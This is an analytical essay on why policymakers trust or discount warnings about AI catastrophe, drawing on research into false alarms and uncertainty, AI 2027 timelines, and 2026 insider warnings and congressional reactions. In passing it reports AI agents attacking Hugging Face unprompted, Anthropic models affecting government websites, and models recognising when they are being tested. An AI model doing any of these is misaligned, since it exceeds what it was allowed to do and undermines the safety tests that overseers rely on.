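Tornado warnings come closest to a test of the model, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three in four are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US areas with different shares of false alarms from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, a typical difference between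 areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, and concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by warning either more or less readily.

Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of the storm about what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or protected themselves in other ways, but they didn't seem to know that their counties had more false alarms. Nearly 65 percent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. The county's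 actual record did not predict their ratings. People seem unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

Later surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states suggest otherwise. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect* that neither the number of tornado warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether people took protective action. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false.

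False alarms may therefore make people somewhat less responsive, but there is no sign that people stop responding altogether. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather provider thought false alarms were less common. A legislator who likes an advocate may be just as forgiving, though political opponents will usually keep track of the advocate's false alarms and remind others of them.

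Officials who say nothing also run a risk. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976–77 with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand. The feared eruption at La Soufrière did not come, but people later judged the evacuation justified, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism. The paper recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, the way fire-danger ratings do, so that a quiet week doesn't look like a failed prediction.

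Forecasts of an apocalypse, unlike those of volcanic eruptions and tornadoes, have no record of coming true. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) note in *Apocalypse now* that people can only ever observe them failing. They collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had expired without the catastrophe, according to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Forecasts made before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and later ones an average of 21.

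Rode and Fischbeck think this record damages trust in climate science, but they counted forecasts and did not measure trust. Still, they sensibly advise forecasters to make small, short-term predictions regularly and say how uncertain they are, so that people can judge the forecasters before they make a big prediction.

### Stating a range

About 43 percent of those climate forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81 percent of their forecasts, and other people in fewer than half of theirs. The forecasts that left it out tended to be more visible online, so an advocate may conclude that admitting uncertainty is a mistake.

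Experiments on trust give some reason to think otherwise. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming.

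Across the three topics, people shown a number with no uncertainty rated their trust in it at 4.52 out of 7. Those who saw the range rated it 4.31, which was not significantly different statistically, and those who read the vague sentence rated it 3.51. The range had no effect on trust in the report's writers, while the vague sentence lowered it slightly. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they found that a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence by 0.55. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to its uncertainty.

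The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website. Some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly at most and did not affect trust in its source.

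AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, from a group that studies AI forecasts, concludes from the 2020 experiments that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". This is probably right for facts about the present, but a forecast of catastrophe is different. Van der Bles and colleagues tested figures that statisticians had already measured, and they cite a large literature showing that people dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. One of their wide ranges put a fall in unemployment at between 17,000 and 215,000, but readers could still see that unemployment had fallen. An official can conclude much less from an estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1 and 50 percent.

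Experts may lose more credibility by disagreeing with each other than by giving a range. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, sources tend to seem less credible when half the experts say one thing and half deny it than when all the experts agree that the matter is uncertain. Officials usually hear experts disagree about AI, with one witness predicting extinction and the next calling it fantasy. They might trust both witnesses more if the two signed a joint statement on what neither of them knows.

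### Scientists who understated

People who worry about false alarms tend to assume that experts exaggerate. Climate science is a good place to check, because some of its forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies that made this comparison for forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

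In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than climate models had simulated, and the panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release. Some forecasts were too high, such as those for temperature in the first IPCC report, but Brysse and colleagues found more understatement than exaggeration. Their suggested explanation is that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, because their profession values restraint and critics may accuse them of alarmism.

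In a review for Science Feedback, climate scientist Alexis Berg of Harvard rejected a stronger version of this claim, that the field had completely underestimated the pace of warming, and said that its projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Brysse and colleagues also say that later temperature projections matched observations and that the larger misses were in sea level and ice.

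AI researchers aren't necessarily understating the danger as well. The IPCC works by consensus, which discourages dramatic claims, while a researcher can post a warning on X without anyone's agreement. But officials shouldn't automatically discount every expert warning. A committee report on AI that many governments have to approve may well understate the danger, even if some of its authors are much more alarmed in private.

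### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known public timeline for AI, imagines how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything. US vice-president JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview in May 2025, while the psychologist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on a report in The Guardian.

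In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give 2 percent to 2025, 8 percent to 2026, 15 percent to 2027, 14 percent to 2028, 11 percent to 2029 and 50 percent to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25 percent.

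If 2027 then passes quietly, going by the earlier table, an official who had understood the forecast should cut her trust from 50 to 44 percent. One who had taken the title as a 90 percent prediction would cut it to 10 percent, even though the forecasters had told both the same thing. The explanation came more than seven months after the title, so it probably reached few of the people who had heard the title.

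Kokotajlo's team moved its dates back around the turn of the year. It now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and gave no date for the end of humanity. The Croatian outlet tportal asked in its headline, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. Kokotajlo had written on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his team's forecasts had already been later than 2027 when they published it. Although tportal and Antena 3 relied on the same Guardian report, tportal put human extinction in the scenario in the middle of 2030 and Antena 3 put it in the mid-2030s.

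Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predicted when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and now thought it doubled every 4 months.

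He also lowered the bar for AI to replace the engineers. He had assumed it would have to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one-year tasks. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so in a simple extrapolation at four months per doubling, the lower bar alone brings the date forward by about six months. This may be a good judgement, but an official who sees only "mid-2028" can't tell that the date depends this much on the forecaster's impression of a single model.

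In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task would be enough to replace engineers, or whether any length would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Moving dates in both directions is a good sign in a forecaster, because someone who follows the evidence should sometimes be surprised each way. But an official who read only the January headlines would think the latest change was to later dates.

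Experts who expected slower progress have also been badly wrong. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey the year before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the tournament gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025.

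Some people who warn about AI give wide date ranges, which protect them from being proved wrong. Larsen (2023), who then ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, told a US government advisory committee in October 2023 that he saw "a significant chance" that AI would pose significant threats to national security in the next 3 to 10 years. He admitted that past predictions had been wrong in both directions, and argued only that it was unwise to be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away. This was honest, but his window runs until October 2033 and "significant" is vague, so nobody will be able to say that he was wrong, and the committee will learn little about his judgement. A shorter period, as in Hinton's one-year warning to Congress, lets officials find out whether the warning was right while they are still in office, provided the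 speaker says what would prove it wrong.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Forecasts about coding or mathematics can be checked against what happens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability of extinction can't be checked this way and that governments shouldn't rely on them.

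"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" describes three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count accidents among thousands of similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and observations, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the personal judgement of forecasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants had months to read and answer each other's arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

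A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show which group to believe about such rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.1 percent. The first forecast implies a 37 percent chance that none of the disasters happens, and the second implies a 90 percent chance. If none happened, that would be only weak evidence that the second forecaster was more accurate, and AI extinction provides just one case instead of 100.

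Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a large enough harm can justify almost any policy, however unlikely the harm is. A policy can also increase the danger, for example by leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need reasons the public can examine before restricting what people do, and favour measures that would help even if the extinction risk were negligible.

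The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to estimate its probability. If it turns down a cheap precaution against extinction, it is acting as though the risk were very small or the precaution useless, and it has no better evidence for either assumption. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* describes a related idea from the environmental movement, that people should hedge against a serious risk without waiting for certainty.

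Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on what the measure costs. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a $1 trillion AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 3 percent. A law that costs $5 billion and halves the chance would be worth $1.5 billion to the first adviser and $15 billion to the second, so only the second should support it. Both should support a $15 million testing laboratory that removes a hundredth of the risk, because it would be worth $30 million to the first and $300 million to the second. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that "halves" and "a hundredth" are also guesses. Still, an advocate who asks for a cheap measure may not have to win the argument about probabilities, while one who wants a ban on superintelligence has to persuade people that the risk is substantial.

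### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired and about 100 experts helped to write, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to decide before there is much scientific evidence about a risk. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to do anything.

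One proposal is to agree on the response now and leave the date open. Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes commitments of the form "if an AI model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", which include delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse before releasing it.

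A commitment like this cannot become a false alarm just because a year has passed. It also lets people with very different timelines agree without settling the date. If the safeguards would cost a company $100 million, someone who sees a 2 percent chance of ever needing them takes on an expected cost of $2 million by agreeing. In return, someone who thinks the danger is close gets a rule that will apply when it arrives.

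The "if" in these commitments depends on tests that detect the ability before the model is in use, and developers may not find everything a model can do. A company can also raise a voluntary threshold as its models approach it. Larsen warned in 2023 that voluntary commitments might be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, because companies have strong financial reasons to keep building larger systems even when the risks are severe. He wanted a federal office that would license frontier models and could pause dangerous projects in an emergency.

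If-then commitments also don't remove the need to prepare early. Safeguards may take longer to develop than the warning time the tests provide, so somebody has to fund the work before the evidence arrives. Governments need to prepare early too. The amendment Sobel drafted in Britain would let a minister shut down AI systems in an emergency, but this power would help little unless officials had already worked out how to recognise the emergency and whom to call.

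## Who gives the warning and what they stand to gain

Officials often have to decide before a forecast comes due, and few of them can check the technical argument behind it, so they judge the speaker instead. They can ask how well the speaker knows the subject, what the speaker gains if people believe the warning, and what the speaker gave up to deliver it. Car owners judge mechanics the same way. A mechanic who says the engine needs replacing knows far more about it than the customer, but he also earns more from a new engine. If he says it only needs a $20 hose, the customer will believe him at once, because he earns less from that repair.

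The people who have worked with the newest AI models mostly work for companies that sell them, so it is hard to separate what they know from what they stand to gain. Most academics can use a model only after its release. When insiders gave warnings in 2026, many politicians responded by asking what the companies wanted.

### A letter, a resignation and an essay

In late July about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued statements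 of support, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised this because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

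The letter is good evidence that many people who know the technology are worried about its speed, but weaker evidence of how worried they are, since employees risk little by signing something their bosses have signed too.

Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

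Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares became his to keep. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from pushing up the company's value. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would start to if the race continued. He was mostly giving his judgement of where the industry was heading and did not claim to have caught his employer doing something wrong, though people often called him a whistleblower.

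Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was starting to help build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without anyone telling them to. He admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, partly because it had failed to filter out faulty training environments.

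He proposed three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work in their offices with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require a waiver from US antitrust law. Finally, the democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company without slowing it down. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

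### How Washington reacted

Several Republican senators thought the companies were after money or protection from competition. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking", or using government to gain profits that a company could not earn in open competition. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked him to regulate them had really wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products that they would sell later. Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026), published on 23 September, quotes all three.

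President Trump had already called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reported. Democrats mostly wanted a stronger response. But Josh Hawley, a Republican, was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Trump ally Steve Bannon was due to speak at the same AI conference as Bernie Sanders.

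Scott also asked why anyone with a family would build something that could kill them. Coxon had answered in his posts, which The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* quotes at length. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed somebody less careful would get there first if they stopped. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble". Wanting to get there before a less careful rival is a coherent reason for building something dangerous, but a company that only wanted money would give the same one.

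By October the irritation had spread to both parties. On 24 October, Curi (2026) reported in Axios (*Washington's message to AI execs*) that legislators were tired of executives who promised both prosperity and doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" in a letter to him.

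David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had made the same complaint in March, saying that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). But people who share this distrust can draw opposite conclusions from it, so an advocate who hears that a legislator distrusts Anthropic can't tell from that alone how the legislator will vote. Khanna wants the decisions taken away from the companies, which means more regulation, while Moreno thinks the companies should stop frightening people.

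Some of the anger was about Anthropic's conduct. Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

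The company then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed until then, and its head of public affairs soon backed away from parts of the bill. Critics also attacked the bill for defining an AI catastrophe as an incident that kills at least 50 people. That criticism was less fair, because some state laws, including California's, also set a death threshold. The late disclosure probably did more harm to Anthropic's credibility, since a company that asks the government to take AI incidents seriously should report its own quickly.

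### Three suspicions and a reply

In October Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is a co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to refute the suspicions, which he divided into three. The first is that the warnings are advertising, because an AI system that could kill everyone must also be good enough to run a customer's business. The second is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that protect them from competitors. Alexander thinks all three are clearly false.

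Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His best-known examples are Bengio and Hinton. He also cites former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander overstates when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google for about ten years, until 2023. But Hinton still gives the warning now that he has left.

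Critics of the warnings can have financial interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If officials discount Amodei's warnings because he owns shares in Anthropic, they should also discount LeCun's view because of his company.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives were worried before they had AI companies. Amodei took part in a written debate about superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Ten months before he helped to start OpenAI, Altman made the remark about the end of humanity that Blumenthal later read out in the Senate.

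This is strong evidence that they did not invent the fear to sell a product, but much weaker evidence against the suspicion of regulatory capture. In the same 2015 text, Altman wrote that ideal regulation "would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who sincerely believes this, and counts his own company among the good guys, will also believe that rules favouring it are good for humanity. Legislators still have to check such rules as carefully as if a cynic had proposed them.

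Finally, Alexander says that if these were corporate plots, they would be incredibly dumb. The warnings do seem to have failed as advertising. By the time Curi wrote, they had annoyed senators in both parties, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies, and polls showed that a majority of Americans thought AI was bad for society. If the companies hoped to distract people from present harms, that failed too, as November's local votes against data centres showed. But companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies, so a bad result is only weak evidence that there was no plot.

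### Would a slowdown protect Anthropic?

Regulatory capture is the most plausible of the three suspicions, because companies have often benefited from rules on their own industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation that covers them, and that it is designed mainly for their benefit. This would be his answer to Trump, who asked when an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies the argument to Anthropic, claiming that new companies would struggle to afford the tests and audits, and that an antitrust waiver would let established companies act as a cartel by agreeing to hold back their products.

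A limit on speed could also hurt the leading company most. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead of a smaller rival, and a new law delays only the most capable models by six months. The rival would then be six months behind. But if the law required every developer to spend $500 million a year on tests, the rival would close, while Anthropic would pay and continue. Both laws would "pace the frontier", and Amodei could use the same words to support either.

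Legislators therefore don't need to determine Amodei's motives. They can exempt small developers, fund tests with a levy based on revenue, and put a time limit on any antitrust waiver. Opposition from Anthropic would be good evidence for the cynics' view, while its acceptance of these changes would make the suspicion matter much less.

If an official is sure that Amodei would give the warning whether or not it was true, the warning is no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the danger. Similarly, if a burglar alarm salesman would always say there are burglars in town, his saying so is no evidence either way. Some of the senators who dismissed the warnings seem to have concluded that they were false because the people giving them would have said the same thing anyway.

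### What a resignation proves

A costly signal is an action that is worthwhile for someone sincere but too expensive for someone pretending. Suppose two researchers each hold $2 million in shares that they will lose by resigning. One believes the company may get her children killed, and would pay more than $2 million to say so freely. The other doesn't believe this, but would enjoy being famous and expects to make $500,000 from a book. Only the first resigns, so the public can tell which of them is sincere. If the shares were worth only $200,000, both would resign and the public couldn't tell.

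Coxon's resignation is therefore stronger evidence of his sincerity if he gave up more. Alexander thinks Coxon probably lost millions of dollars. Mills gives no amount, but reports that Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. That weakens the evidence slightly, because he could gain if frightening talk about powerful AI raises share prices. But he also accused OpenAI of recklessness before an audience of 100 million, which was unlikely to raise the value of its shares.

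Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, claims that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Even if true, this would prove little about Coxon's motives, since someone who believed that everyone might die would also want as many interviews as possible.

It is reasonable to conclude that Coxon was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is as serious as he says. She guesses that 60 percent of researchers with his experience would come to fear it if it were real, and 30 percent would even if it were not, because they spend their days with other people who fear it. If she becomes completely certain that he means every word, her estimate should rise to

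0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 18 percent.

He could have given up ten times as much money without raising it any further, because she already has no doubt about his sincerity.

The number of people who might have resigned matters as well. If AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of quitting in protest in a given year even if AI is safe, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will, so the first resignation is almost no evidence of danger. On average five people would quit, so an official should start to worry if 20 do. Alexander says there are dozens of former insiders like Coxon, but he doesn't say how many left without any such worry, or stayed because they disagreed.

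Officials can learn more from an insider by asking about specific things the insider has seen. Coxon told Mills that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. An outside evaluator could check this claim, and the result would matter to a legislator whose bill relies on safety tests.

### What the warning cost Anthropic

Amodei took a smaller personal risk than Coxon because he kept his job and his shares. But he called for a slowdown just before his company was due to go public. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, people speculated that the company would have to amend its filing, accept a lower valuation or postpone the sale. Altman said that OpenAI no longer planned to list in 2026, because of "everything happening with safety".

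The warning may also have helped legally. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia University, told Hindustan Times that a company is less exposed to claims of securities fraud if disaster strikes when it has properly disclosed its risks. Anthropic went ahead with the sale that autumn at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It had reportedly hoped for $2 trillion, but many things affect a share price, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the essay.

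At the end of November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage in making a new model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the passage. Such a delay is a better signal of sincerity than an essay, because each week gives competitors time to catch up. But the public has only Anthropic's word for it, and the company might have needed those weeks anyway. The evaluators working in its offices would be well placed to find out.

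### What other researchers think

Officials who distrust everyone in the industry could ask independent scientists. Alexander cites a survey, which he dates to 2024, in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. In an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, about 40 percent had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. Concern has probably grown, although different people answered each time.

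Advocates sometimes overstate this result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the Washington state broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question, as Alexander quotes it, also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. A sceptic could correctly cite the same survey to say that the typical researcher thinks a disaster probably won't happen. But an unlikely disaster can still justify precautions, just as a bridge with a 10 percent chance of collapse would be closed to traffic.

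Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent did safety research. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
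|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |
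| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Field found that respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could switch off a misbehaving system. Those who expected AI to act more like an agent, with drives of its own, tended to reject both ideas. Giving a sceptical official another estimate of the probability of doom may therefore not address the real disagreement, which is about whether an AI system could ever resist being turned off.

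The two sides overlap more than this suggests. If 77 percent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 percent think the risk is overstated, at least 20 percent think both. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and often hears people on television put it at 50 percent could sensibly hold both views.

About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas. Field infers that better explanations would help, and he may be right. But the people who knew more may have read about AI safety because they were already worried.

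Field's results offer some support for Alexander. Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. If people in industry were exaggerating the danger for profit, we would expect the opposite. However, only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and few are likely to have been executives of frontier companies. The safety researchers averaged 1.57, but there were only about ten of them, most from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. The response rate was 10 percent, so all these figures are rough.

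### How disagreement lets officials wait

Legislators usually can't learn these proportions from a hearing. If a committee invites one witness who is worried about catastrophe and one who isn't, its members see an even split, whether 77 percent of experts are worried or 7 percent. A survey would correct that impression, but legislators hear from witnesses far more often than they see survey results.

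An official who would prefer to do nothing can also use the disagreement as protection. Even without deciding which scientist is right, she can see that waiting is safer for her career. If she waits and a disaster follows, she can say that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told her the fears were overblown. If she passes a costly law and no disaster happens, her opponents will quote LeCun against her.

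Advocates can make waiting harder to defend by asking for something that both groups of experts accept. In Field's survey, only 17 percent of respondents thought that safety work often wastes time, so a legislator who refuses to fund research will find few experts to support that choice. A legislator who refuses to ban superintelligence will find more, because 42 percent thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about.

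### When scientists become advocates

Many scientists worry that people will stop trusting them if they campaign. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six versions of a post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only gave information, in another he called for action on climate change in general, and in two he supported a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear power plants. His credibility was about equally high in every version except the one recommending nuclear power, where it was lower. Trust in climate scientists as a group was much the same in all six.

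This is somewhat reassuring for scientists who warn about AI. Hinton probably loses little credibility by saying that governments should act, though he may lose some with particular audiences if he backs an unpopular remedy. But the participants were members of the public who read one post, and nobody was attacking the scientist at the time. An official may hear from Bengio and then hear an industry lobbyist criticize him the same day.

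Taking sides in an election is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and in a large experiment, Zhang (2023) told a random half of the participants about the endorsement (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*). Trump supporters who were told trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

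Anthropic took a similar risk by funding Public First, which helped elect some prominent Democrats. A Republican senator may now see a warning from Anthropic as coming from a political opponent. Independent scientists who want both parties to listen have good reason to stay out of such campaigns.

### Fellows and evaluators with the same donor

Critics have also asked who pays the supposedly independent experts. In 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. The critics feared the fellows would shift legislators' attention from present harms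 to extinction risk and steer them towards licensing rules that would benefit the leading companies.

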